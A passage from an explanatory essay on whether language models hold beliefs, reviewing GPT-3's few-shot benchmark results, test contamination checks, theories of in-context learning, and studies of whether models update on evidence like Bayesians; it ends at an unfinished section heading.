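If the "yes" answers have a total probability of 0.6, the "no" answers 0.2 and evasions the rest, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Suppose that a model has a degree of belief of 0.7 in $p$ and 0.6 in its negation. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding the squared distances from the truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false. If $p$ is true the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and if $p$ is false it is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Degrees of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1 as probability theory requires, score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate whether or not $p$ is true. The philosopher James Joyce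 proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of degrees, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. This gives a system that aims at accuracy a reason to be coherent, but not a base model, which is trained only to match its text.

An assistant is trained both to predict text and to give true answers, and these aims can conflict. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to give true answers or succeeding in modelling inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues say that an experimenter couldn't tell which from its answers alone, and would need to control how consistent the original training text was.

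Shanahan had argued earlier that post-training changes little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model continues "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. After raters have rewarded neutral answers, it continues with "well-known politician". Shanahan argues that the model is still predicting likely words, but they must now also be words that raters would approve of. In the mixture formula, feedback has shifted weight towards more tactful authors.

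He adds a thought experiment. Given an astronomical number of raters and enough time, one could start from random tokens and reward any that made sense, until the result had the abilities of a model trained on text. He concludes that the finished model matters more than how it was made. If the raters had also rewarded truth, and the two models had ended up with identical parameters, both would give the same probabilities for every prompt. Hofweber and colleagues would still have to say that the rater-trained model might have beliefs and the text-trained model had none. A dispositionalist would have to treat the two models alike, and would test their behavior to decide whether they have beliefs.

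## The 2020 few-shot results and what they measured

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of language tasks. They were studying how well a model could pick up a task from its prompt, not whether it has beliefs, and some of their tests, such as unscrambling words, are mostly relevant to the first question. But their results on factual questions, arithmetic and pairs of sentences are also the first large body of evidence about GPT-3's behaviour, and anyone who identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions needs such evidence.

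Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters by training it further on thousands of examples of the task. Brown and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and varied the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one example question with its answer. A few-shot prompt adds more examples, usually between 10 and 100, which is about as many as fit in the context window.

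### Language models as stores of facts

The factual tests build on *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether a language model could do the job of a database of facts. Such a database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Dante, born in, Florence". Petroni and colleagues turned facts like this into sentences with a gap ("Dante was born in ___") and had each model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. This definition doesn't require the model to be able to do anything else with the fact, so a person who could complete the sentence about Dante without knowing that Florence is a city would pass.

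Of the six models tested, the best was the larger version of BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. On questions rewritten as sentences with gaps, the right word was among BERT's top ten candidates 57.1% of the time. A database built by a program specially trained to extract facts from text reached 63.5%. BERT had no special training, but counting the top ten is generous because its first choice may have been wrong.

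Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern for each relation. They found that other patterns sometimes worked better, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that later experimenters got higher scores from BERT, either by varying the wording or by adding a relevant passage to the prompt. But the scores are a lower bound only on the gaps a model can fill, not on the facts it has stored, because a model can fill some gaps by guessing. It could guess that someone called Giovanni was born in Italy without having stored anything about him. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that when questions that were easy to answer were removed, the score of the smaller version of BERT fell from 32.5% to 23.3% on one collection of facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% on another.

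Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, moved on to ordinary questions. They used T5, a model Google had trained mainly to restore missing stretches of text, and fine-tuned it on questions and answers. They then gave it new questions with nothing to consult, which they compared to a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion.

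Roberts and colleagues put the word "knowledge" in quotation marks when describing what T5 had picked up in training, and Brown and colleagues did the same when they suggested that larger models absorb more of it. Neither paper explains the quotation marks, but they are a sensible precaution, because on the usual analysis knowledge includes belief, and an exam score shows only that the model produced the right words. Roberts and colleagues add that T5 made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure, so a reader could not tell from an answer alone whether the model had stored the fact.

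### Trivia questions with and without examples

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the three tests that Roberts and colleagues had used. TriviaQA takes its questions from quiz league websites. WebQuestions and Natural Questions use questions that people had typed into a search engine. WebQuestions pairs them with entries in a database, and Natural Questions pairs them with Wikipedia articles. GPT-3 got none of this supporting material. In the few-shot setting, its prompt contained 64 other questions with their answers, drawn at random from the same test's training set.

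| Percentage correct | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| T5, fine-tuned after extra training on names and dates | 60.5 | 44.7 | 36.6 |
| Fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents | 68.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

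On TriviaQA, GPT-3 with 64 examples did better than a system that could look things up. It did worse on Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues attributed this partly to the questions, which are very detailed and often depend on particular Wikipedia articles.

The answers were marked by a program, which in the standard procedure ignores capitalization, articles and punctuation and checks whether the answer matches one on a list. Sometimes the list includes unlikely answers. For a question about the painter of "Nude Descending a Staircase", TriviaQA accepts both "Marcel Duchamp" and "R. Mutt", a name Duchamp used as a joke. But correct answers are sometimes marked wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. Asked where the United States launches space shuttles from, T5 had named a launch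 pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the only answer on the list was "Florida". In 20 cases the answer was right but worded differently, in another 20 the list left out correct answers, and 17 questions had no definite answer without knowing the date or the article they referred to. Correcting for these problems raised T5's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. Nobody did the same for GPT-3's answers in the 2020 paper, but its scores on Natural Questions are probably too low for the same reasons.

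Multiple-choice tests left the experimenters with another decision. The obvious method is to see which answer the model finds most probable, but some phrases are common whatever the question. For a few tests, Brown and colleagues therefore divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:":

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

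In one science question, GPT-3 has to choose which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "wet palms" has a probability of 0.006 after the question and 0.00003 after "Answer:" alone, while "dry palms" has 0.004 and 0.00001. Under the first method, GPT-3's answer is "wet palms", which is more probable after the question. The second method divides the first probability by the second, which gives 200 for "wet palms" and 400 for "dry palms", the correct answer. Brown and colleagues used the second method on the tests where it had raised the score on a separate set of practice questions. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model can do, but it favoured methods that made GPT-3 right more often.

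### Why larger models answered more questions

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so differences in their scores come from size. The table gives the few-shot scores, with two-digit addition for comparison.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
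| 350 million | 16.3% | 12.6% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 19.6% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 27.7% | 17.0% | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 71.2% | 41.5% | 29.9% | 100.0% |

On TriviaQA, the score rose by roughly 20 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Brown and colleagues cautiously suggest that a larger model has room for more facts. A small model may learn a famous fact that appears in thousands of documents, while only a large model has room for an obscure one that appears twice. If each answer switches from wrong to right at a particular size, and that size differs between facts, the average over thousands of questions will still rise steadily. The smooth curve is therefore not evidence that models come to believe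 individual facts gradually.

Addition scores followed a different pattern, staying low up to 6.7 billion parameters and then jumping to 55.5% and 100% in the two larger models. A single method solves every addition problem, so a model that learns it should improve on all of them at about the same time.

### One model, several scores

The WebQuestions results are the hardest to interpret in terms of belief. Of the test's 2,032 questions, GPT-3 answered about 290 correctly with no examples and about 840 with 64 examples in the prompt. Its parameters were the same both times, and the examples could seldom have contained the answer to the question being asked. GPT-3 must therefore have already been able to produce about 550 more correct answers than it gave without examples.

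Brown and colleagues think that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, may have been unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the examples helped it adapt. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, their co-author Amanda Askell compares fine-tuning to cramming for one particular exam, and a few-shot prompt to reading the instructions and a few sample questions before starting. A student who does better on a history exam after seeing sample questions has learned from them that the examiner wants a name rather than an essay, but hasn't learned any history.

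Some of the zero-shot failures were probably of this kind. A model gets no marks if it replies with a correct full sentence when the list has only a name, or if it continues with another question. In other cases GPT-3 may have given a false answer without the examples and a true one with them, which would matter much more for belief. The published scores do not separate these cases or show how many answers changed. The TriviaQA score rose from 64.3% without examples to 71.2% with them, so answers changed on at least 6.9% of the questions, but the true figure could be much higher if some went from right to wrong.

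*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found a similar gap in another model, BART, which had trouble retaining details from its training and also had trouble answering questions about the details it did retain. Whether a model believes a fact that it retains but fails to give when asked depends on the account of belief. A representationalist can say that the fact is in the model and the question failed to bring it out, like a name on the tip of someone's tongue. But this requires a state that represents the fact, and a score doesn't show what that state is like. On Schwitzgebel's weaker notion of belief*, the model has to give the answer consistently when asked directly. GPT-3 fails that condition for any fact it could produce only after 64 examples.

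Even the correct answers are weak evidence of belief by this standard. The tests used only one wording for each question and did not check whether GPT-3 relied on the answer elsewhere. The score of 71.2% therefore measures how often GPT-3 produced an acceptable string of words in one kind of prompt. Guessing would score far lower, since GPT-3 had to write each answer rather than pick from options. The result is some evidence of belief, but most of the conditions remain untested.

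### Whether GPT-3 had already trained on the tests

GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, and so did many of the test questions. If the text included a question with its answer, GPT-3 could have repeated the answer without having any other information about the topic. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove overlapping passages before training, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

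"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked after training for overlap between the test questions and GPT-3's training text. It flagged a question if a run of words in it, usually 8 to 13 words long, also occurred in the training text. It then compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on the unflagged ones. On TriviaQA, it flagged 1,390 of 7,993 questions. GPT-3 got 70.8% of the flagged questions right and 71.3% of the others. On WebQuestions, the corresponding figures were 41.6% and 41.5%. On Natural Questions, it flagged only 52 of 3,610 questions, too few to affect the result.

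The check did find problems with other tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the unflagged questions. A model one twenty-fifth the size showed a similar drop, though it could memorise much less, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove this, and marked the result with an asterisk. They also found that the training text contained 132 problems from a pronoun test, in a different format.

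This is good evidence that copied questions did not produce the trivia scores. It cannot rule out paraphrases, because a quiz page that puts the same question in other words shares no long run of words with the test. Brown and colleagues also note that the unflagged questions might happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorising. They think this is unlikely because so many tests showed no difference.

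Contamination matters less for whether a model has beliefs than for measuring its ability, since people learn many facts from quiz books and believe them. But a model that has memorised a question and its answer might give that answer only when it gets that question, so a correct answer would be weaker evidence of a state that the model can use in other contexts.

### Arithmetic

Arithmetic gives a better chance of telling stored answers from worked-out ones. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests, each with 2,000 random problems in plain English, such as "What is 98 plus 45?" They put 50 solved problems in the few-shot prompt and counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 98.9% on two-digit subtraction, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Its addition and subtraction scores fell to about 25% with four-digit numbers and less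 than 10% with five-digit numbers. It scored 29.2% on two-digit multiplication.

There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and few of their sums have ever appeared on a web page. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17, or 0.8%. For subtraction they found 2. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17 additions, that would account for less than one point of its 80.2% accuracy. The search would have missed other formats, such as columns in a table, but these are very unlikely to have contained most of the remaining sums. Two-digit addition, however, has only 10,000 possible problems, and the paper reports no such search for them, so GPT-3 could have memorised many of the answers.

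GPT-3's mistakes also suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling memorised sums. Brown and colleagues noticed that it often failed to carry a 1. In 556 + 497, for example, the units add up to 13, and failing to carry the 1 into the tens column gives 1,043 instead of 1,053. This is a natural mistake for a program that works with columns, but a program that had confused one memorised sum with another would have no particular reason to be off by exactly ten.

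Whatever GPT-3 was doing, it was not the method children learn in school, applied with occasional slips. If the score of 80.2% came from three columns, each with the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be the cube root of 0.802, or about 0.93. Four columns would then give a score of about 75%, and five about 69%. The real scores were about 25% and less than 10%. GPT-3 had a method that worked beyond the examples in its training text but soon broke down as the numbers grew. (Its tokens can contain several digits at once, so the columns were not neatly laid out for it, which may be part of the reason.)

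These results count against the idea that GPT-3 was just an enormous table of replies. They also complicate the comparison with an encyclopedia, which contains only the sums printed in it, because GPT-3 could produce correct sums that probably appeared nowhere in its training text. On a representational account, this supports the case for belief, because a program that adds must contain something that stands for the numbers and affects the result. But adding correctly does not show that GPT-3 believed the sum, since a pocket calculator also works out sums that nobody has stored in it, and most people would not say that it believes them. To show belief, GPT-3 would have to do something more with the result, such as use it in another problem or reject a false total. Brown and colleagues did test two-step problems with one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). GPT-3 got 21.3% of them right, so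 it had trouble using one result to obtain the next.

### Comparing two sentences

Some of GPT-3's worst results came from tasks that required comparing two pieces of text. One of these, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In Brown and colleagues' sample question, the word is "outfitter". One sentence is about supplies for a safari, and the other is about a man buying boots for a walking holiday. The expected answer is "no", though many readers would probably say "yes".

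In two other tests, RTE and ANLI, the model reads a passage and judges whether a statement follows from it. RTE allows two answers. ANLI adds a third, for statements the passage neither supports nor contradicts. ANLI's questions were collected in three rounds, with the aim of finding ones that language models got wrong. One passage quotes a politician who complains that opponents have just expanded a tax loophole. The statement to judge is that the loophole is now gone, and the correct answer is "false".

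| | Random guessing | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 50% | 49.4% | 76.1% |
| RTE | 50% | 69.0% | 92.5% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 33% | 36.8% | 73.8% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33% | 34.0% | 50.7% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33% | 40.2% | 48.3% |

GPT-3's few-shot results varied by task, though they are usually summarized as "near chance". On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance. On RTE it did clearly better than chance, and almost as well as a fine-tuned BERT. On the third round of ANLI, its score was nearly halfway between chance and the best model's score. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at about 1.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The smaller models stayed at chance on ANLI. GPT-3 was therefore poor at judging whether one statement follows from another, but it had some ability to do so.

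Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-3's longer texts sometimes "contradict themselves", and one of their own samples seems to do so. They gave GPT-3 a headline about a split in the United Methodist Church and a subtitle saying that opponents of gay marriage would form their own denomination. GPT-3's article first describes the new church as conservative, but two sentences later the people leaving to found a church are those who opposed stricter rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings. The two descriptions could both be true if both sides were leaving, but the article doesn't mention two new churches.

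The two weaknesses may be connected. A system that cannot tell when one sentence implies another would seem unable to notice that it has contradicted itself, and so unable to correct the contradiction. On most accounts, a believer must be able to adjust its beliefs to fit one another at least some of the time.

But a model can write consistently without being able to answer questions about consistency. In another test, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to two endings for a short story, rather than asking it which ending fitted. In one story, Bob has no money for petrol, and a cashier offers to pay if he comes back later with the money. The endings are that Bob believed there were good people in the world and that he reflected on how unfriendly the world was. GPT-3 gave the right ending a higher probability 83.2% of the time with no examples and 87.7% with 70.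 So the earlier text affected what GPT-3 was likely to write next, usually in the right direction. This could prevent many contradictions without a separate step to detect them, but it would not fix a contradiction already written, because GPT-3 could not delete text.

People miss contradictions too. Brown and colleagues asked readers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of a series of articles, including the Methodist one. That article fooled more readers than any other by GPT-3, and only 12% of the judgements on it were correct. The readers could presumably have spotted the contradiction if someone had pointed to the two passages and asked whether they were consistent, but GPT-3 in 2020 might have missed it even when asked.

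Askell suggests another explanation in her contribution to Zimmermann and colleagues. GPT-3 may have been able to do these tasks but failed to understand from a short prompt what they were. Its score on WiC with no examples fits this very well, because it got 0% where random guessing would give 50%. A model that understood it had to answer "yes" or "no" would almost certainly have done better, so its replies must have been something else. The WebQuestions results also show how far a score can fall when the model has too little information about the format.

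The explanation works less well for the few-shot results. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on WiC, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. It could make some other kinds of comparison, though. On 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, such as finding the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", it scored 65.2%, against 57% for the average applicant. The examples made that task clear enough. Askell's suggestion remains possible, because failed prompts can't prove that no better one exists. But without a prompt that works, the suggestion isn't evidence that GPT-3 had the ability.

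Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design explained its poor result on WiC. Information in GPT-3 moves only forward through the text, so the model cannot use the second sentence to revise its vectors for the first. BERT processes both sentences together. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6% on WiC, which is consistent with this explanation, but unlike GPT-3, it had also trained on the task.

Later models have settled part of this question. The leading models of 2026 can judge whether one ordinary sentence follows from another, and they can solve research-level problems in mathematics, where each step must follow from earlier ones. Many of them still write one token at a time from left to right, so this design does not in itself prevent a model from comparing sentences. They also do arithmetic far beyond GPT-3's range, often by writing out the steps or running a program. Their scores on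 factual questions are harder to compare with those of 2020, because an assistant that searches the web is not relying only on what it learned in training. GPT-3's failures on WiC and ANLI are therefore evidence about GPT-3, and give no reason to think that a current model could not recognise a contradiction in its own answers.

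## Whether learning from examples in the prompt is a change of belief

People can revise their beliefs when they learn more. GPT-3's parameters do not change while it reads a prompt, but its answers often improve when the prompt contains instructions or worked examples. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The name suggests that GPT-3 learns something new from the examples, as a student does from a textbook. But the examples might only indicate which task the user has in mind, among those GPT-3 can already do.

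### Invented words and scrambled words

Two of the 2020 experiments look most like new learning. In the first, Brown and colleagues defined made-up words and asked for a sentence using each one. A person wrote the first sentence, about an animal called a "whatpu", and GPT-3 wrote the other five. For "farduddle", defined as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". Its weakest sentence, for "screeg" (to swing a sword at something), described people who "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then went out for ice cream.

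The training text almost certainly did not contain these meanings, so GPT-3 got them from the prompt. It is less clear how much of each meaning it got. A "Burringo" was defined as a car with very fast acceleration, but GPT-3 wrote only that a father drives one to work every day, which could be true of any car. Its sentence for "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, would also fit a guitar.

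The second experiment used puzzles made from 10,000 common words. GPT-3 had to recover the original word when given an instruction alone, one solved example, or 100.

| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
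| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn these tasks from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples and such puzzles are probably rare on the web. The table also fits a more modest explanation. A single example produced 37 of the 59 points that GPT-3 gained on inserted symbols, and one example shows very little about how to remove symbols but a lot about what the puzzle is. Reversing letters is an equally simple rule, and 100 examples of it did not help at all. (GPT-3 reads tokens rather than letters, which makes all of these puzzles harder for it than for a person.)

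Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from examples in the prompt or recognises tasks it learned during training. They described a spectrum that runs from recognising a task whose examples closely resemble the training text, to recognising the same task in a new format, to adapting to a particular style of a general task such as question answering, to learning a skill entirely from scratch. They thought GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, and that tasks with invented or scrambled words were the likeliest cases of learning from scratch. They also said it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch.

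### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out a theory for the recognition end of the spectrum. Each document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as being a collection of short biographies, that affects all of its sentences. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

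$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

This is the same mixture formula as the one for authors, with concepts in their place. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to the continuation "Polish".

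Suppose there are only two concepts, a list of nationalities with a prior probability of 0.3 and a list of occupations with a prior probability of 0.7. In a list of nationalities, a person's nationality follows "was" with probability 0.8, and in a list of occupations it does so with probability 0.1. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of nationalities by 8, from 3:7 to 24:7 after Einstein and 192:7 after Gandhi. The probability that the list is one of nationalities therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.77 and then 0.96, and the probability of "Polish" rises from 0.31 to 0.64 and then 0.78.

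The prompt doesn't give Curie's nationality, so the model must already have been able to produce "Polish". The examples only raised the probability that a nationality was the kind of word to produce. If anything here counts as a belief, the one that changed is about the text ("this is a list of nationalities"), not about Curie. The 64 examples that nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions could have worked in the same way.

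Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor of such documents makes the best possible predictions once the prompt has enough examples, even though a prompt is odd text in which "German" is followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi". They then trained small models on artificial documents with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. If GPT-3 worked like these models, it could not have learned the symbol puzzle from scratch. But a model trained on five concepts is a poor guide to one trained on a large part of the web, which might do a new task by combining familiar operations such as copying and deleting.

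### Examples with the wrong answers

If a model only needs the examples to recognise the task, wrong labels might not lower its scores much. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving models prompts with 16 examples and replacing the correct labels with random ones. The tasks included judging whether a tweet contains hate speech. They tested six models, including GPT-3, with two ways of computing the answer, on up to 26 sets of questions. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and the average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

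Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how to lay out the answer. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning can also mean adapting to the format.

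This is strong evidence for recognition on familiar tasks, but not on all tasks. Min and colleagues note that performance on artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels, and that one model lost nearly 14 points on a test about financial news when the labels were random. Random labels also contradict one another, so they give a model no alternative rule to follow. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse when the labels were consistently swapped.

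In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues tested models of different sizes on prompts with swapped labels. For example, every favourable film review was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to 0%. The small models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models of 2020, including the largest, fell to about 50% accuracy, the level of chance. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples against the ordinary meaning of the words. Large models also did well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", which they could only interpret from the prompt.

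Recognising a familiar task does not easily explain these results, though a defender of Xie's theory could reply that the web contains games of opposites and codes with arbitrary names. The results also do not show that the model changed its beliefs about the reviews. A teacher who learns that a colleague marks correct answers with a cross will read the crosses properly without thinking the answers are wrong. Similarly, text-davinci-002 may have picked up one text's convention for using the word "negative".

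Wei and colleagues found that versions of Google's PaLM trained on instructions were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following swapped labels. When the examples had swapped labels, the original PaLM gave the true label as little as 31% of the time, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance.

### The order of the examples

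Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 with the same correct examples in different orders. With four film reviews in the prompt, a version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 54.3% in one order and 93.4% in another. The largest version's scores could also vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. Changing the layout of the prompt affected scores too.

They traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 tended to give answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers that came near its end, and words that are common on the web. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On the factual fill-in-the-gap sentences of Petroni and colleagues, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.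 Someone who reads that one person was born in Florence has no reason to think that the next person was too.

Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-3's bias toward certain answers by giving it a review that consisted only of "N/A". In one prompt, it gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for the bias, they divided each answer's probability by its probability for the "N/A" review, as Brown and colleagues had done with the bare word "Answer:". A review at 55% positive would then count as negative, because 0.55/0.618 is smaller than 0.45/0.382. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. GPT-3 had therefore often distinguished good reviews from bad ones even when its most probable answer was wrong, and anyone who inferred its beliefs from that answer would have missed this.

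### Whether the updates follow the rules of probability

The order of independent observations, such as tosses of one coin, should make no difference to a Bayesian, someone who revises degrees of belief by the rules of probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property. After $n$ observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

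$$P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

For example, someone who starts with no view about a coin and sees 6 heads in 8 tosses should put the chance of heads at (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7. If they imagine one more toss, their next prediction will be 8/11 after an imagined head and 7/11 after an imagined tail. The average is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11, which is 0.7 again. Imagined tosses provide no new information, so they should not change the prediction on average.

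To explain why this matters, Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results. If a company has a language model invent the other 50, the invented patients should not change the expected result. If they do, the model has treated its own inventions as evidence.

Falck and colleagues gave models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families a sequence of coin tosses and had them continue it. After 50 tosses, most models passed when they wrote 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures became more frequent when the models wrote 100 more. The largest GPT-3 was among the models closest to a Bayesian on the coins. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short descriptions of patients. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.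 They acknowledged that their tests were small and artificial, and that a long continuation is likely to contain a slip even if slips are rare at each step.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, defend a weaker version of the Bayesian view. They traced the effects of order to the way models encode each token's position. They also found that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies, most clearly when there were few observations. For example, if a coin is flipped once and lands heads, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, but a Bayesian who started with no view about the coin's bias would give heads a 2/3 chance on the next flip.

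Exact Bayesian updating is too strict a test of belief, because people have beliefs and do not update them exactly either. The direction and size of a model's errors are more informative. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that models update roughly as a Bayesian would but give less weight to older evidence. For example, if an observation lost a tenth of its remaining weight at each step, after ten steps it would count for about a third as much as a new one. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger base models are more consistent with the theorem, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate it in context.

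### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can give the same answer but differ greatly in how readily they would change it. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both support a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the prediction the "content" of a belief and use "weight" for the number of new observations the prediction is worth.

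They gave models some evidence about a coin, added $m$ new tosses and measured how far the final answer depended on the share of heads in the old evidence ($a$) and in the new ($S$). The weight is then

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

If raising the share of heads in the old evidence by 10 percentage points raises the answer by 8 points, and the same change in 16 new tosses raises it by 2, then the old evidence has four times the weight of the new tosses. It therefore counts as much as 64 tosses.

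A Bayesian would give a weight of 64 tosses to both a written-out record of 64 tosses and a one-line summary of them. Li and colleagues found that nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the record a weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary a weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and then gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67. Of three leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

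Li and colleagues suggest that the open models estimate the weight of the evidence behind an answer each time from the text in their context, rather than keeping a count of that evidence. If so, an instance is like a person who can't remember why they hold an opinion and must check their notes whenever someone challenges it. That person still has an opinion, but how firmly they hold it depends on how they wrote the notes.

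The weight of a prior also affects how to read a result in *AutoDiscovery* (2025). A model that had strongly favoured a hypothesis received 25 facts supporting it and 25 against, and its degree of belief dropped to 0.51. Combining its prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74. The paper concludes that the model ignored its prior. But a prior of 0.9 with the weight of 10 observations should drop to about 0.57 after such evidence, while one with the weight of 100 should drop only to about 0.77. So the drop to 0.51 is a serious mistake only if the model had reason to hold its earlier view firmly.

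### When the prompt contradicts stored information

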